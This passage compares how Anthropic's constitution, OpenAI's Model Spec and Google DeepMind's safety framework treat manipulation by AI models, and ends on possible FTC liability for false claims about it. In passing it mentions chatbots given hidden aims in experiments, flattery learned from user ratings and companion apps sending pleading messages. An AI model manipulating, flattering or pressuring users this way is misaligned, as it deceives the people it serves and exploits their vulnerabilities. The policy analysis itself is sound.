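Companies' own rules can cover influence that the law does not forbid. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Under the constitution's test of openness, something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. These rules apply whether or not the influence causes harm, so Claude should not use subliminal messages even to help a smoker quit. A business that builds a product on Claude also may not have it manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency.

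OpenAI's Model Spec, the published rules for its models, gives more weight to purpose. The 2025 versions forbid a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selectively emphasising viewpoints. They allow persuasive political writing for a general audience, but not content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. A rule about agendas covers the hidden aims that researchers gave chatbots in experiments, but it less clearly covers flattery that a model has learned from users' ratings, because that flattery may serve no agenda.

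Google DeepMind defines harmful manipulation as exploiting emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices. Its safety framework has an exploratory "critical capability level" for such manipulation, which King describes as covering models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, in ways that could lead to severe harm. Because the level depends on what a model could do if misused, a model could reach it without ever having manipulated a customer, and a companion app that sends pleading messages to every user could remain far below it.

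Users generally cannot sue a company just because its model broke one of these internal rules. But published rules are also statements to customers. If a company advertised that its chatbot never manipulates people while knowing that it regularly did, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive without having to prove that the chatbot harmed anyone's mental health.
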